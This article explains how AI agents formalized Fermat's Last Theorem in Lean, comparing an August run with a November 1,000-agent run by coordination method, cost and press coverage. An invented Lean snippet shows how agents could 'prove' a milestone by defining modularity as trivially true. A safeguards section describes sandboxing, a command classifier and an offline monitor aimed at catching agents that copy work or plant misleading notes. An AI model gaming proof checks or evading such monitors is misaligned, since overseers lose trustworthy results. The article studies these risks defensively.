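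Additions to Mathlib can also break the proofs. Tactics like `simp` search the library for facts they can use, so a new fact can change what they do. To protect the proofs, the agents' system started each file with a generated block of code that switches off many of these facts. These blocks make up 31% of the code by size.

The team still had trouble when it upgraded from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 and to the matching version of Mathlib. The upgrade changed 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files (26%), and 5,672 of those needed individual repairs.

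Upgrades have caused problems throughout Lean's history. According to a Computational Complexity blog review (2026) of a book about Lean, people constantly had to update their libraries until Lean's development settled down. The Fermat proof shows that upgrading code outside Mathlib can still take a lot of work.

### Why Mathlib would not take it

The proof would fail most of Mathlib's automatic entry checks. For example, more than 900 of its files exceed the limit of 1,500 lines, compared with two in Mathlib itself. Mathlib also requires a written explanation for every definition and major theorem. According to the project's introduction to the code, the proof is not meant for Mathlib in its present form.

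Agents could probably fix much of this by splitting files and writing explanations. The lack of generality is a bigger problem. Mathlib's maintainers want each theorem stated once, in its general form, so that people can use it for many purposes. Turning the agents' version of Ribet's theorem into the general one would take new mathematics in Lean, not just tidier code.

Even then, someone would have to review it. Adding 13 million lines would take about fifty years at the average pace of Mathlib's first nine years. The Next Web reported in early September that more than 600 proposed changes were active in the review queue. It also reported that Buzzard, a Mathlib maintainer, thinks reviewers are reluctant to look at AI-written code because most such submissions are poor.

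Mathlib allows AI-written code, but its rules in mid-2026 required contributors to disclose their use of language models and to understand everything that an AI had written for them. Nobody can currently claim to understand all the code in the Fermat proof. Mathlib suggests a separate repository for projects that want to move quickly, which is how Anthropic published the proof.

#### What people could reuse

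The agents had to build many objects that Mathlib lacked, including modular curves and their Jacobians, Hecke algebras, Tate curves and finite flat group schemes. Claude suggested that people could develop these for Mathlib themselves, using the agents' files as a reference. They would then know one series of definitions and lemmas that works in Lean, which is often hard to find out in advance.

Buzzard was more optimistic about building on the code directly. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, he says AI-written formalizations "are now robust enough to be built upon", because the proof has many layers that rest on one another. The two views are compatible. The proof shows that agents can build on their own definitions for thousands of theorems, but those definitions only had to serve one purpose.

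Chen and colleagues describe a procedure on Prove2Me that makes it easier to check what a piece of Lean code means before reusing it. An agent translates the code back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the original source, and a person then compares the translation with the textbook. People don't have to read Lean, but they still have to compare every statement they want to rely on.

Another possibility is a separate library for AI-written code. Lean users discussed one in February 2026, before the Fermat proof existed, and called it "sloplib". Chris Birkbeck, who helped formalize the theorem for regular primes, suggested treating it as a test version of Mathlib (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). AI would quickly formalize a large part of mathematics there, and people would move the useful definitions into Mathlib. Anne Baanen pointed out that such a library would soon need a lot of powerful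 computers.

Chen and colleagues mention Tau Ceti, a project of this kind that is building an AI-written library on top of Mathlib. The library is meant for foundations and excludes results from recent research papers. Any new topic must connect with material already in Mathlib or Tau Ceti.

### What mathematicians learned from it

Buzzard said we learn "essentially nothing" about the mathematics from the formal proof. He had already said he was 99.9% sure the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was correct, and he thinks most number theorists are 100% sure. As far as he can tell, the agents faithfully followed the early literature and added nothing to it.

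The formal proof removes the remaining 0.1% of doubt about the theorem, but it gives less assurance that the papers behind it are correct. Because the agents proved only special cases of the results in those papers, a mistake elsewhere in Ribet's or Mazur's work could have gone unnoticed.

Buzzard was much more excited by what the proof shows about automatic formalization. If AI agents can formalize thousands of pages of literature in eleven days, he expects them to start formalizing new research as it appears. This would make reviewing mathematical papers far less painful. He adds in Anthropic's announcement that the same techniques will help people check mathematics written by language models, which currently takes a great deal of effort.

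Buzzard also hopes to find gaps in his field's literature. Some papers assume results that are "known to the experts" but that nobody has written down properly, and a computer would flag each one. He calls himself paranoid about the state of the Langlands program, and he looks forward to finding out whether his worry is justified.

The August run only partly supports these predictions. The agents worked from a careful exposition of a proof that experts had studied for thirty years. A new paper may contain gaps or errors, which the agents would have to recognize and either fix or report. Cost could also be an obstacle, since few authors can afford six billion output tokens to check a paper.

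Anthropic's announcement describes a smaller experiment in which its researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to have agents formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. The theorem, which dates from 1937, states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Its proof is much shorter than that of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the experiment suggests that formalizing a major result does not always require a company's resources.

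Bailey, who writes about mathematics and computing, said the news had shocked the mathematical community. The Next Web contrasted the proof with the mathematician Timothy Gowers's argument in August that the AI breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs. The Fermat formalization is a proof, but it does little to answer Gowers if his point was about discovery, because Wiles and others had already discovered the argument. The Next Web calls verification the easier half of the work.

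Anthropic expects mathematicians to publish explanations written for people alongside formal proofs, and does not think the formal proofs should replace them. It suggests that formal proofs may be the only feasible way to keep up with the amount of mathematics that AI produces. The papers the agents followed already explain the Fermat proof, but if an AI proved a new theorem, someone would still have to write the explanation.

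### Why the Imperial project continues

Buzzard titled his post "FLT: Anthropic has beaten me to it", and he admits that a naive reader might think he has no work left to do. For one of his aims, he had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. The agents went well beyond that and proved the whole theorem, by the older route.

His reasons to carry on are the other two things he promised. His additions to Mathlib were still unfinished when he wrote the post in September 2026, and the agents' code can't replace them because it can't go into Mathlib as it stands.

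He thinks the interactive document about the modern proof is perhaps his most important promise. He guesses that Anthropic is unlikely to make one, since the company will feel that its job is done. The agents' code also contains no formal version of the modern proof, because they formalized the 1995 argument.

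## November 2026: how the 1,000 agents were organized

The agents of the August run had a platform built for formalizing mathematics and a researcher who occasionally told them what to work on. Anthropic then tested whether a team of agents running a newer model could reproduce the result without either. Peng and four others wrote up the new experiment. The agents ran an early version of Fable 5.2 because the experiment was one of the models' prerelease tests, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

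The question matters beyond mathematics because Prove2Me took months of specialized work and is useful only for formalization, while programmers use the tools in the new experiment for almost everything.

### The starting materials

Martin and colleagues gave the agents:

- 60 statements to prove, namely Fermat's Last Theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, each with a one-line informal description
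- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route to the proof
- the definitions that the 60 statements use
- 47 lemmas that the August agents had already proved

The prompt also described the available tools. The agents received no other guidance on how to prove the theorem.

The one-sentence sketch can't have helped much with the details, since a sentence can name the main steps, such as the Frey curve, its modularity and Ribet's theorem, but can't prove any of them. In August the agents had followed a 154-page exposition. In November they had no such text and no internet access, so much of the mathematics between the main steps had to come from what the model had learned in training.

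The milestones probably helped more. Anthropic already had a complete formal proof when it set the task, so it could choose milestones it knew were true and useful. The August agents had to find their own intermediate statements, and some turned out to be false. Milestones also let one agent assume a result and work on what follows from it while another agent is still proving it.

The 60 separate statements also make progress easier to measure. In August, the final theorem remained unproved until the last few seconds of the run. A team that fails to reach the final theorem can still get credit for the other statements it proves.

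#### Why the definitions matter

Fermat's Last Theorem needs only definitions from Lean and Mathlib, but a milestone about modular curves or Galois representations may need many that Mathlib lacks. If the agents could choose these definitions themselves, they could make a milestone trivial. Here is an invented example:

```lean
def IsModular (E : WeierstrassCurve ℚ) : Prop := True
theorem modularity (E : WeierstrassCurve ℚ) : IsModular E := trivial
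```

The first line defines every elliptic curve (and every other equation of the right form) to be modular. The second line "proves" that every such curve is modular, and Lean accepts it. The name `IsModular` suggests a deep theorem, but the code has no mathematical content. Fixing the definitions in advance gives each milestone a definite meaning, so agents can't prove it by choosing a trivial definition.

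Supplying the definitions also removed a part of the task that Buzzard had found AI to be bad at before the August run. The November agents started with the definitions that the main statements needed, and they could still write more for their own lemmas.

#### The 47 lemmas

The final theorem of the August run depends on 29,511 theorems, so 47 lemmas are about one in every 630. The count is a poor measure of how much work the lemmas saved, because proofs of the August theorems range from a line or two to thousands of lines. Having a lemma can also spare the agents from proving many others that it depends on.

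Nobody directed the agents during the run, but the milestones, definitions and lemmas chosen beforehand gave them mathematical direction. The experiment therefore tested whether agents could organize and complete the proof with that head start, not whether they could work out a route to it from scratch.

### A separate machine for each agent

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. The sandbox had a file editor and a shell for running commands. Lean and Mathlib were preinstalled because the agents could not download anything.

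The language model itself ran elsewhere. Its only connection to the sandbox was a gateway, a program that passed on permitted requests. Checking a proof might go like this:

1. A program in the sandbox, the agent loop, sends the agent's conversation so far through the gateway to Claude.
2. Claude replies with a command, such as `lake build`, which compiles a Lean project.
3. An automatic check approves or blocks the command.
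4. If the check approves it, the command runs in the sandbox. Perhaps Lean reports an error on line 40.
5. The agent loop adds the error message to the conversation and sends it back to Claude, which edits line 40 and tries again.

The gateway also carried requests to the team's two shared resources, a code repository and a database. Both were outside the sandboxes.

#### The trials with 100 agents

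In earlier trials, Martin and colleagues had run all the agents on one machine, which reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processor time.

This problem is worse in Lean than in many other programming tasks. A Lean process that loads all of Mathlib can use several gigabytes of memory, and a difficult proof can keep a processor core busy for minutes. Even on the large machine that compiled the August proof, each of a hundred agents would have had less than one core and about 5 gigabytes of memory. Each agent's copy of the project also takes up disk space.

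When 100 agents share a machine, one agent's mistake can affect all of them. If an agent starts a proof search that fills the memory, the other 99 may lose their running programs too.

For the final run, each of the 1,000 agents had a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own share of memory, disk and processing power. An agent that ran out of memory would therefore stop only its own work. But agents could no longer look at one another's files, so they needed other ways to share what they had done.

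### The shared code

The agents shared their Lean files through Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code. Each agent had its own branch, a parallel version of the project where it could write unfinished or broken code without affecting the other agents. The team's common version was the main branch.

After proving a statement, an agent built the proof and checked it with Lean's tools. It then opened a merge request, a proposal to add its branch's changes to the main branch. A grader checked the proofs submitted there. The repository also held the team's written plans.

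Git combines changes automatically if they affect different parts of the code. If two agents rewrite the same line, someone has to choose between the versions. A less obvious problem arises when one agent renames a lemma while another writes a proof that uses the old name. The changes are in different files, so Git reports no conflict. Each branch compiles on its own, but the combined version doesn't, because the new proof uses a name that no longer exists.

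Prove2Me's fixed cards avoided this problem. The November team went back to a shared repository, which the agents that formalized the combinatorics textbook had also used. The run shows that agents can finish a very large proof this way, at least when each has its own branch and machine and the team keeps a separate record of who is doing what.

### Claiming a task in the database

That record was in Postgres, a widely used database system. The agents sent it commands from the shell in SQL, the usual language for databases. They used it to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work, and it also held instructions for the team.

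Martin and colleagues chose a SQL database because it can organize almost any kind of information, can cope with 1,000 agents writing to it at once, and was already familiar to Claude. The second of these is harder than it sounds. Consider an invented table of tasks:

| id | task | owner |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Compute the discriminant of the Frey curve | helper_208 |
| 42 | Show that X₀(2) has genus 0 | |
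| 43 | Show that the Frey curve is semistable | |

Helpers 7 and 512 look at the table at the same moment and see that task 42 has no owner. Helper 7 writes its name in the last column, and a fraction of a second later helper 512 replaces it with its own. Helper 7 doesn't notice, so both agents spend the next few hours proving the same thing.

Helper 7 can prevent this by checking the owner and claiming the task in a single command:

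```sql
UPDATE tasks SET owner = 'helper_7'
WHERE id = 42 AND owner IS NULL;
```

The second line applies the change to task 42 only if the task has no owner. Postgres runs the command as a transaction, which means it makes all of the command's changes or none of them. It also locks the row for task 42 until the transaction finishes.

Suppose helper 512 sends the same command with its own name just after helper 7. Its command waits for the lock. Once helper 7's transaction finishes, Postgres rechecks the condition for helper 512, finds that task 42 now has an owner, and changes nothing. Helper 7 gets the reply `UPDATE 1`, meaning one row changed. Helper 512 gets `UPDATE 0` and can look for another task.

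The condition `owner IS NULL` is essential. Without it, if both agents first read the table and then wrote their names, helper 512 could overwrite helper 7's claim under Postgres's default settings, even if each agent put its two steps in one transaction. The agents have to use the database correctly to avoid double claims, which is one reason it helps that Claude already knows SQL.

A transaction can also contain several commands. Suppose helper 7 decides to split its task in two:

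```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO tasks (id, task) VALUES
  (44, 'Show that X₀(2) covers the sphere in three sheets'),
  (45, 'Find where the sheets meet');
UPDATE tasks SET task = 'Use 44 and 45 to compute the genus of X₀(2)'
WHERE id = 42;
COMMIT;
```

Other agents see none of these changes until the final line, `COMMIT`, takes effect. If helper 7's machine fails before that, Postgres discards the changes, so no agent finds two new tasks without the instruction that explains what they are for.

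If the table also listed each task's dependencies, it would contain much of the same information as Prove2Me's dependency graph. But unlike Prove2Me, an ordinary database lets an agent mark a task as finished even if its proof is wrong. Other agents can use the log to choose what to work on next, but only Lean and the grader can determine whether a statement has a valid proof.

#### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

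Anthropic had already tried a simpler way of claiming tasks in a project that InfoQ (2026) covered in February. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. They had no lead agent and no database. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared Git repository, and if another agent had already claimed it, Git forced the second agent to pick a different one. This worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, since each agent could work on a different test. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, because that was one giant task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved the problem by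 using GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files and the agents' compiler for a random selection, so that different agents ran into different bugs. In two weeks and for just under $20,000, the team produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux. It still relied on GCC for one part of the startup code on x86 processors, and its assembler and linker, the tools for the last steps of compilation, were unreliable.

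### One lead and 999 helpers

A record of claimed tasks is useful only if someone has divided the work into tasks. Carlini had to find a way to do this for the Linux kernel in the compiler project, while in the Fermat run it was one agent's job.

Martin and colleagues made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers. They told the lead to split the problem into parts and assign them, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to check with it if a task was unclear. They imposed no other structure on the team.

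The 60 statements were far too few for 1,000 agents. An even split would have put nearly 17 agents on each statement, so the team had to break the statements into much smaller pieces. The August proof gives an idea of how many pieces there might be, with almost 500 theorems for each of the 60 statements.

A single lead could easily have become a bottleneck. If it had written to one helper per minute, it would have needed more than 16 hours, over half of the 28.7-hour run, to reach every helper once. With a database, a lead can add hundreds of tasks in one command and let the helpers claim them. A helper that finishes early can also find more work without waiting for the lead.

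Other experiments at Anthropic varied how much structure the agents got. The company gave several swarms of agents 12 hours each to build a browser-based text fantasy game. As in the Fermat run, every agent had its own virtual machine and access to a shared repository, but the agents communicated through a forum. The basic prompt told them only to form teams and work together, while another specified which kinds of teams to form. The company chose a game because the parts of a large software project depend on one another in ways that change as the project grows, which makes coordination much harder than on independent tasks.

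The prompt for the Fermat run fell between those two. It specified who was in charge but let the lead decide how to divide the mathematics and whether to group the helpers into teams.

#### The reminders

During the run, the harness sent the lead 19 automatic messages. Each gave the time remaining and encouraged the lead to keep going. If they were evenly spaced, one arrived about every hour and a half.

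Carlini's account of the compiler project helps explain why such messages are useful. He found that Claude cannot tell the time and, if left alone, may spend hours running tests instead of making progress. He also notes that an agent working on a long problem tends to solve part of it and then stop to wait for input, so he ran each agent in an endless loop that gave it a new task whenever it finished one. In the Fermat run, a lead that stopped too early could have left 999 helpers without direction.

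Unlike Peng's August remarks about priorities, which required some understanding of the proof, the November reminders contained no mathematical advice and could have been automated.

#### The same number of agents with another model

The helpers, the database and the reminders do not seem to have been enough by themselves. The Chinese technology blogger 拆机笔记 (2026) reports in *AI30小时搞定费马大定理形式化，学数学还有用吗？* that 1,000 Claude Opus 5.5 agents completed 26% of the work in 18 hours and then made almost no progress.

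This figure is secondhand, but it fits the August run, whose early attempts began well and then failed. A team can make quick progress at first by proving the easier statements, which need little coordination. The harder ones depend on long chains of lemmas by many agents, so a team that plans badly or misunderstands the mathematics can stall even with plenty of agents left. The figure does not show whether planning or mathematics was the problem for Opus 5.5.

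### The safeguards

A thousand agents that run commands for more than a day can do damage by accident or because the model pursues something its developers did not intend. Martin and colleagues used several layers of defence because they believed no single layer was enough to contain a team of agents.

The first was the sandbox, where the agents had no internet access and could reach the outside only through the gateway. This limited the harm any command could do. It also protected the experiment, because an agent that could browse the web might have copied the published August proof.

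The second layer was a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as safe and unsafe. It checked every shell command and file edit before the action took effect. People could not have done this by hand, because even if each agent took one action per minute, the team would take about 1.7 million actions in 28.7 hours.

At that volume, a classifier that wrongly blocked one harmless command in a thousand would interrupt the team about 1,700 times. A more lenient classifier would interrupt the team less often but let through more of the commands it was supposed to stop.

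The third layer was a monitor that reviewed each of the team's actions offline, separately from the live run. Offline review is too late to prevent an action, but it can take longer over each case because it doesn't delay the agents. It can also look for patterns across actions. For example, copying a file, renaming it and adding it to a repository are each routine, but the sequence may reveal that an agent was passing off someone else's work as its own.

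Separate sandboxes do not completely isolate the agents from one another, because they must read the same notes and build on the same code to work as a team. If one agent writes a misleading note in the database, hundreds of others may act on it. The grader would reject an invalid proof that resulted, but it would not detect an agent that wasted other agents' time or gave them improper instructions. Detecting such problems requires monitoring the agents' actions as well as checking their proofs.

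## The 1,000-agent result compared with the August run

The 1,000 agents finished their proof in 28.7 hours. Martin and colleagues report that the agents used one-third as many output tokens as the August team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. Based on the August figures, that is about two billion tokens and 1.9 million lines of Lean.

| | August run | 1,000-agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal research model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
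| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | About 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Platform | Prove2Me | Git repository and Postgres database |
| Human direction | Occasional remarks on priorities | None during the run |
| Starting material | Goal statement, a 154-page exposition, code from failed attempts and from two human projects | 60 statements, their definitions, a one-sentence sketch, 47 proved lemmas |

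### Where the time went

Eleven days is 264 hours, which is about 9.2 times 28.7 hours. The August run was a few hours short of eleven days, so the ratio is closer to 9.

The November team wrote less in total and also wrote more per hour. The August agents produced six billion tokens in 264 hours, or about 23 million an hour. The November agents produced two billion in 28.7 hours, or about 70 million an hour. The two effects multiply:

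264 ÷ 28.7 = (6 billion ÷ 2 billion) × (69.7 million ÷ 22.7 million) ≈ 3 × 3.07 ≈ 9.2

The November team had at least ten times as many agents as the August team (taking "dozens" to mean fewer than 100), but it only tripled the hourly output. The average November agent wrote about 70,000 tokens an hour, or 19 a second. The August average was about 230,000 an hour if the team had 99 agents, and higher if it had fewer.

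A slower model is an unlikely explanation, because Fable 5.2 generates text up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The November agents probably spent much of their time waiting for Lean to compile, for the lead to assign work, or for another agent's lemma. The August harness was also based on Claude Code, where agents can start their own helpers. If Anthropic didn't count those helpers as separate agents, the August average would be inflated.

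10,000 agents would probably not have finished in three hours. Agents can't start on the pieces of a hard statement until someone has worked out how to split it, and some pieces need long proofs. In August, one 7,300-line proof took a single agent more than two hours.

The 28.7 hours also come from a single successful run. Another run with the same model and materials could be much slower if, for example, the lead divided up Ribet's theorem less effectively.

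### Why the proof was shorter

The August proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib, as DAPLab pointed out in September. At 1.9 million lines, the November proof would be a bit shorter than Mathlib. (If Anthropic measured it against the August proof without generated boilerplate, it has about 1.5 million lines.)

About 2.5 million lines of the August code were boilerplate, and about a fifth of the lines in its proof files duplicated material in other files. In November, the agents shared one repository, so an agent that needed a small lemma could import it instead of copying it.

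But this explains only part of the difference. Taking out the boilerplate and a fifth of the remaining lines still leaves about 8.4 million, more than four times the length of the November proof. The newer model may have found shorter arguments or stated its lemmas in a more reusable form. The milestones could also have kept the agents from building things they didn't need, although fewer than 3% of the theorems proved in August went unused.

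Token use fell by a smaller proportion than the proof's length. The August team spent about 460 output tokens per line of the finished proof, and the November team spent about 1,080. Leaving out the August boilerplate raises the August figure to about 570, so much of the gap remains. The tokens include messages, plans and abandoned drafts as well as Lean code, so the November agents may have discarded more work or spent more effort on each line they kept.

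### What the tokens would cost

Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, down from $50 for Fable 5.1 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). At that price, two billion tokens cost $80,000, compared with The Next Web's estimate of $300,000 for the August run. The estimated cost therefore fell by a factor of 3.75, which is a factor of 3 from using fewer tokens multiplied by 1.25 from the lower price.

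Both estimates leave out input tokens, which could cost as much as the output. Each time an agent acts, the harness sends its whole conversation back to the model. Anthropic caches recent conversations and charges much less for rereading them. For Fable 5.2, it charges $0.20 per million tokens, or 1/200 of the output price.

Suppose an agent's conversation has grown to 100,000 tokens and its next message is 500 tokens long. Rereading the conversation costs 2 cents, the same as writing the message, so an agent that works in many short steps, as one does when fixing Lean errors, can easily double its bill. Waiting is also expensive, because the cheaper of the two cache options lasts five minutes. If a Lean build takes longer than that, the harness has to store the conversation again at $10 per million tokens, which comes to $1 in this example.

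The estimates also leave out the computers. Running 1,000 virtual machines for 28.7 hours is 28,700 machine-hours, not counting the shared repository, the database, the safety classifier and the monitor. The estimates don't cover the trials with 100 agents or the failed attempts before the August run either.

The $80,000 is the cost of formalizing the theorem a second time, with milestones and lemmas that Anthropic could supply because it already had a proof. A team working on a theorem that nobody had formalized would not have that help.

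### Which team had the easier task

The August team had two advantages that Anthropic deliberately removed in November, one of which was the Prove2Me platform. Martin and colleagues give the platform more credit than Anthropic did in its September announcement, writing that moving to it solved the problem of agents losing track of the project and no longer working together. DAPLab likewise calls it the platform that made the first proof possible. Working without it should have made the task harder.

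The other was Peng, whose occasional remarks on priorities could save a lot of work if the agents were neglecting something important. The November lead had to notice such neglect without help.

Most of the other differences favoured the November team. It had a newer model, many more agents and a machine for each. It also had the milestones, so it could skip some of the work the August agents had done to find out which intermediate statements were true and useful.

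But the August team also started with around 700,000 lines of Lean from its failed attempts, more than a third the length of the November proof, as well as human-written code and a careful exposition. Forty-seven lemmas seem like very little by comparison, though they may have been well chosen, and many of the 700,000 lines were probably poor.

The two runs differ in too many ways for the factor of nine to measure how much better Fable 5.2 is than its predecessor, or how much worse a general-purpose harness is than a specialized one. Separating the causes would take more runs. Giving the August model the same milestones would show what the newer model contributed. Running Fable 5.2 without the milestones and lemmas would show how much the first proof helped the team, and giving it Prove2Me would show whether the platform still helps.

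A different project provides some evidence that Fable 5.2 can organize a large team without a list of milestones. The journalist 余 (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？* that an Anthropic engineer asked the model to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop, with its own kernel, drivers, file storage and windows. However, an operating system can work with many small faults, and its designers can drop a feature that proves too difficult, whereas the agents in the Fermat run could not leave errors in the proof or omit a difficult part of it.

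### Opus 5.5 on the same task

The launch coverage includes a result for one other model, Claude Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token. According to 余, the 1,000 Opus 5.5 agents completed 26% of the work in 18 hours and had got almost no further by hour 30. *最强Fable 5.2震撼发布！费马大定理30小时形式化，全面碾压Opus 5.5* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), also reports 26% in 18 hours and says the team was then completely stuck.

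This is the closest to a controlled comparison, because both runs used the same number of agents but different models. Opus 5.5 was behind even before it stalled. It completed 26% in 18 hours, and at that rate would have needed about 69 hours in total, assuming the remaining work was no harder.

Neither article defines the 26%. It may be the share of the 60 intermediate theorem statements that Opus 5.5 proved, since 余 writes that these statements served to measure progress. But 15 out of 60 is 25%, and 16 is 26.7%, which rounds to 27%. Anthropic may have rounded down, averaged several runs, or given the harder statements more weight.

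The meaning of the figure matters because some statements take far more work to prove than others. Computing the discriminant of the Frey curve takes a few lines on paper, while modularity lifting fills most of Wiles's paper. If the figure is a simple count, the Opus agents may have proved the easiest quarter of the statements and done much less than a quarter of the work.

Users of the two models describe a similar pattern on other tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) finds Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes and worse for editing. He uses it when a task is difficult, very complex or long, and formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem is all three.

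The trading company Jump Trading gave Anthropic feedback, relayed by 余, that suggests what the weaker model may lack. With earlier models, its staff had to spend a lot of time dividing roles in a team of agents to suit each model's strengths. In one test on research tasks, Fable 5.2 filled every role itself, including planner, coordinator and programmer. A satisfied customer's account is weak evidence, and financial research differs from number theory, but a team that can't plan would stall much as the Opus team did.

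A model with a lower price per token can cost more on shorter tasks too. Franzen cites results from FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge into an open-source project. Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting cost an average of $12.82 per task. Fable 5.2 reached nearly the same score for $6.72 at a lower setting because it needed far fewer tokens. At its highest setting, however, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did one setting below.

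### Could the model have learned from the first proof?

Anthropic published the August proof on GitHub on 4 September, just over two months before it announced the November result. The agents had no internet access during the run, but Fable 5.2 could have seen the proof in training. Martin and colleagues' description of the harness doesn't cover the training data.

The timing makes it unlikely that the model had seen much of the published code. AI companies usually stop collecting most of a model's training data months before release, and Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version. But training continues after this collection stops, often on tasks the company sets up itself, and Anthropic had the agents' code and messages from August on.

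Even if the model had seen the August proof, it can't have recited it, because the November proof is only a seventh as long. More plausibly, the model would have benefited from a general memory of which definitions work in Lean and which order of lemmas leads to Ribet's theorem. That could have saved a lot of time, and Claude had suggested that people could use the August files for this purpose.

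The older sources don't explain why the later run was faster, because both models had probably learned a good deal from them. The papers of Wiles, Ribet and Mazur have been available for decades, and the Imperial project had been publishing its blueprint and Lean code since 2024.

One could look for an influence by comparing the two proofs lemma by lemma. Many lemmas will match anyway, because both teams followed the classical route and the November team received some of the August lemmas. Stronger evidence would be an unusual special case or an awkward definition that appears in both proofs but not in any of the papers or the material the November team received.

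### The files of the second proof

Outsiders need the files to make that comparison. For the August proof, they have the repository and Buzzard's report that he compiled it and ran comparator. The November proof appears to have no public repository, and no outside mathematician seems to have reported checking it. 凤凰网's article lists ten web pages as sources, including both of Anthropic's posts, and none is a code repository.

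The missing files have little bearing on whether the proof is correct. Lean and a grader checked the agents' work, and Fermat's Last Theorem also has a human proof and a public formal one. The files matter more to people who want to use or study the second proof.

They would have good reason to, since the November proof is short enough to avoid some of the August proof's worst practical problems. If the build time fell in proportion to the length, the November proof would compile in about 50 minutes on the machine that needs almost six hours for the August one. At Mathlib's average pace, adding the November proof's 1.9 million lines would take about seven years, compared with fifty for the August proof. The definitions may also be better, since Anthropic supplied the ones for the main statements in advance. Mathlib's reviewers would need to see the code to judge whether they are general enough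 for the library.

### What was "first" and what was not

Anthropic described the run in two posts on the same day. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote that the new models had "solved" two open problems about black holes and "formalized the proof of" Fermat's Last Theorem in prerelease tests. The different verbs are accurate because the black-hole results were new, while the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 31 years old.

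Martin and colleagues describe the run more modestly, as a "toy experiment" in which the agents "reproduced" the proof. Engineers use "toy experiment" for a simplified test on a problem whose answer they already know, so the term can apply even to a run with 1,000 virtual machines. "Reproduced" indicates that a formal proof already existed, but it doesn't mean that the agents copied that proof, which was seven times as long.

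The agents were less independent than press reports of the launch often suggested. 余 writes that they started from a minimal prompt, built their own way of coordinating, and used no mathematical references, only a series of intermediate statements for measuring progress. The agents had no papers or textbooks, but the intermediate statements also guided their work, and the 47 lemmas came with proofs. Anthropic also chose the shared tools and the division into a lead and helpers. The agents decided how to use these and how to split up the mathematics.

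凤凰网 went further and announced that AI had, for the first time, independently and completely proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles had proved the theorem, with Taylor's help, by 1995. The agents formalized a known proof, and the August run had already done so, completing Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems, as Xena noted on the day of Anthropic's announcement. The same article later mentions the earlier eleven-day run and correctly describes the new result as a formalization.

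It also claims that work which once required hiring a team now takes 30 hours and computing power that costs as much as a few cups of coffee. The output tokens alone for the Fermat run would have cost about $80,000.

Imperatrice, who got this right, called the run a show of strength. She described the eleven-day run as a first attempt in September, but it took place in August after several failures. A second article on the same Chinese site, 凤凰网's *“全球最强模型”又刷新了，但这还是给人用的吗？* (2026), reports that some people see Anthropic's showpieces as a way to raise expectations of the company's value.

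Anthropic has a financial motive. 余 notes that it was preparing for one of the largest stock market listings in history when it launched the models. But the company disclosed the help that the agents received. Martin and colleagues list the milestones, definitions and 47 lemmas in their second paragraph.
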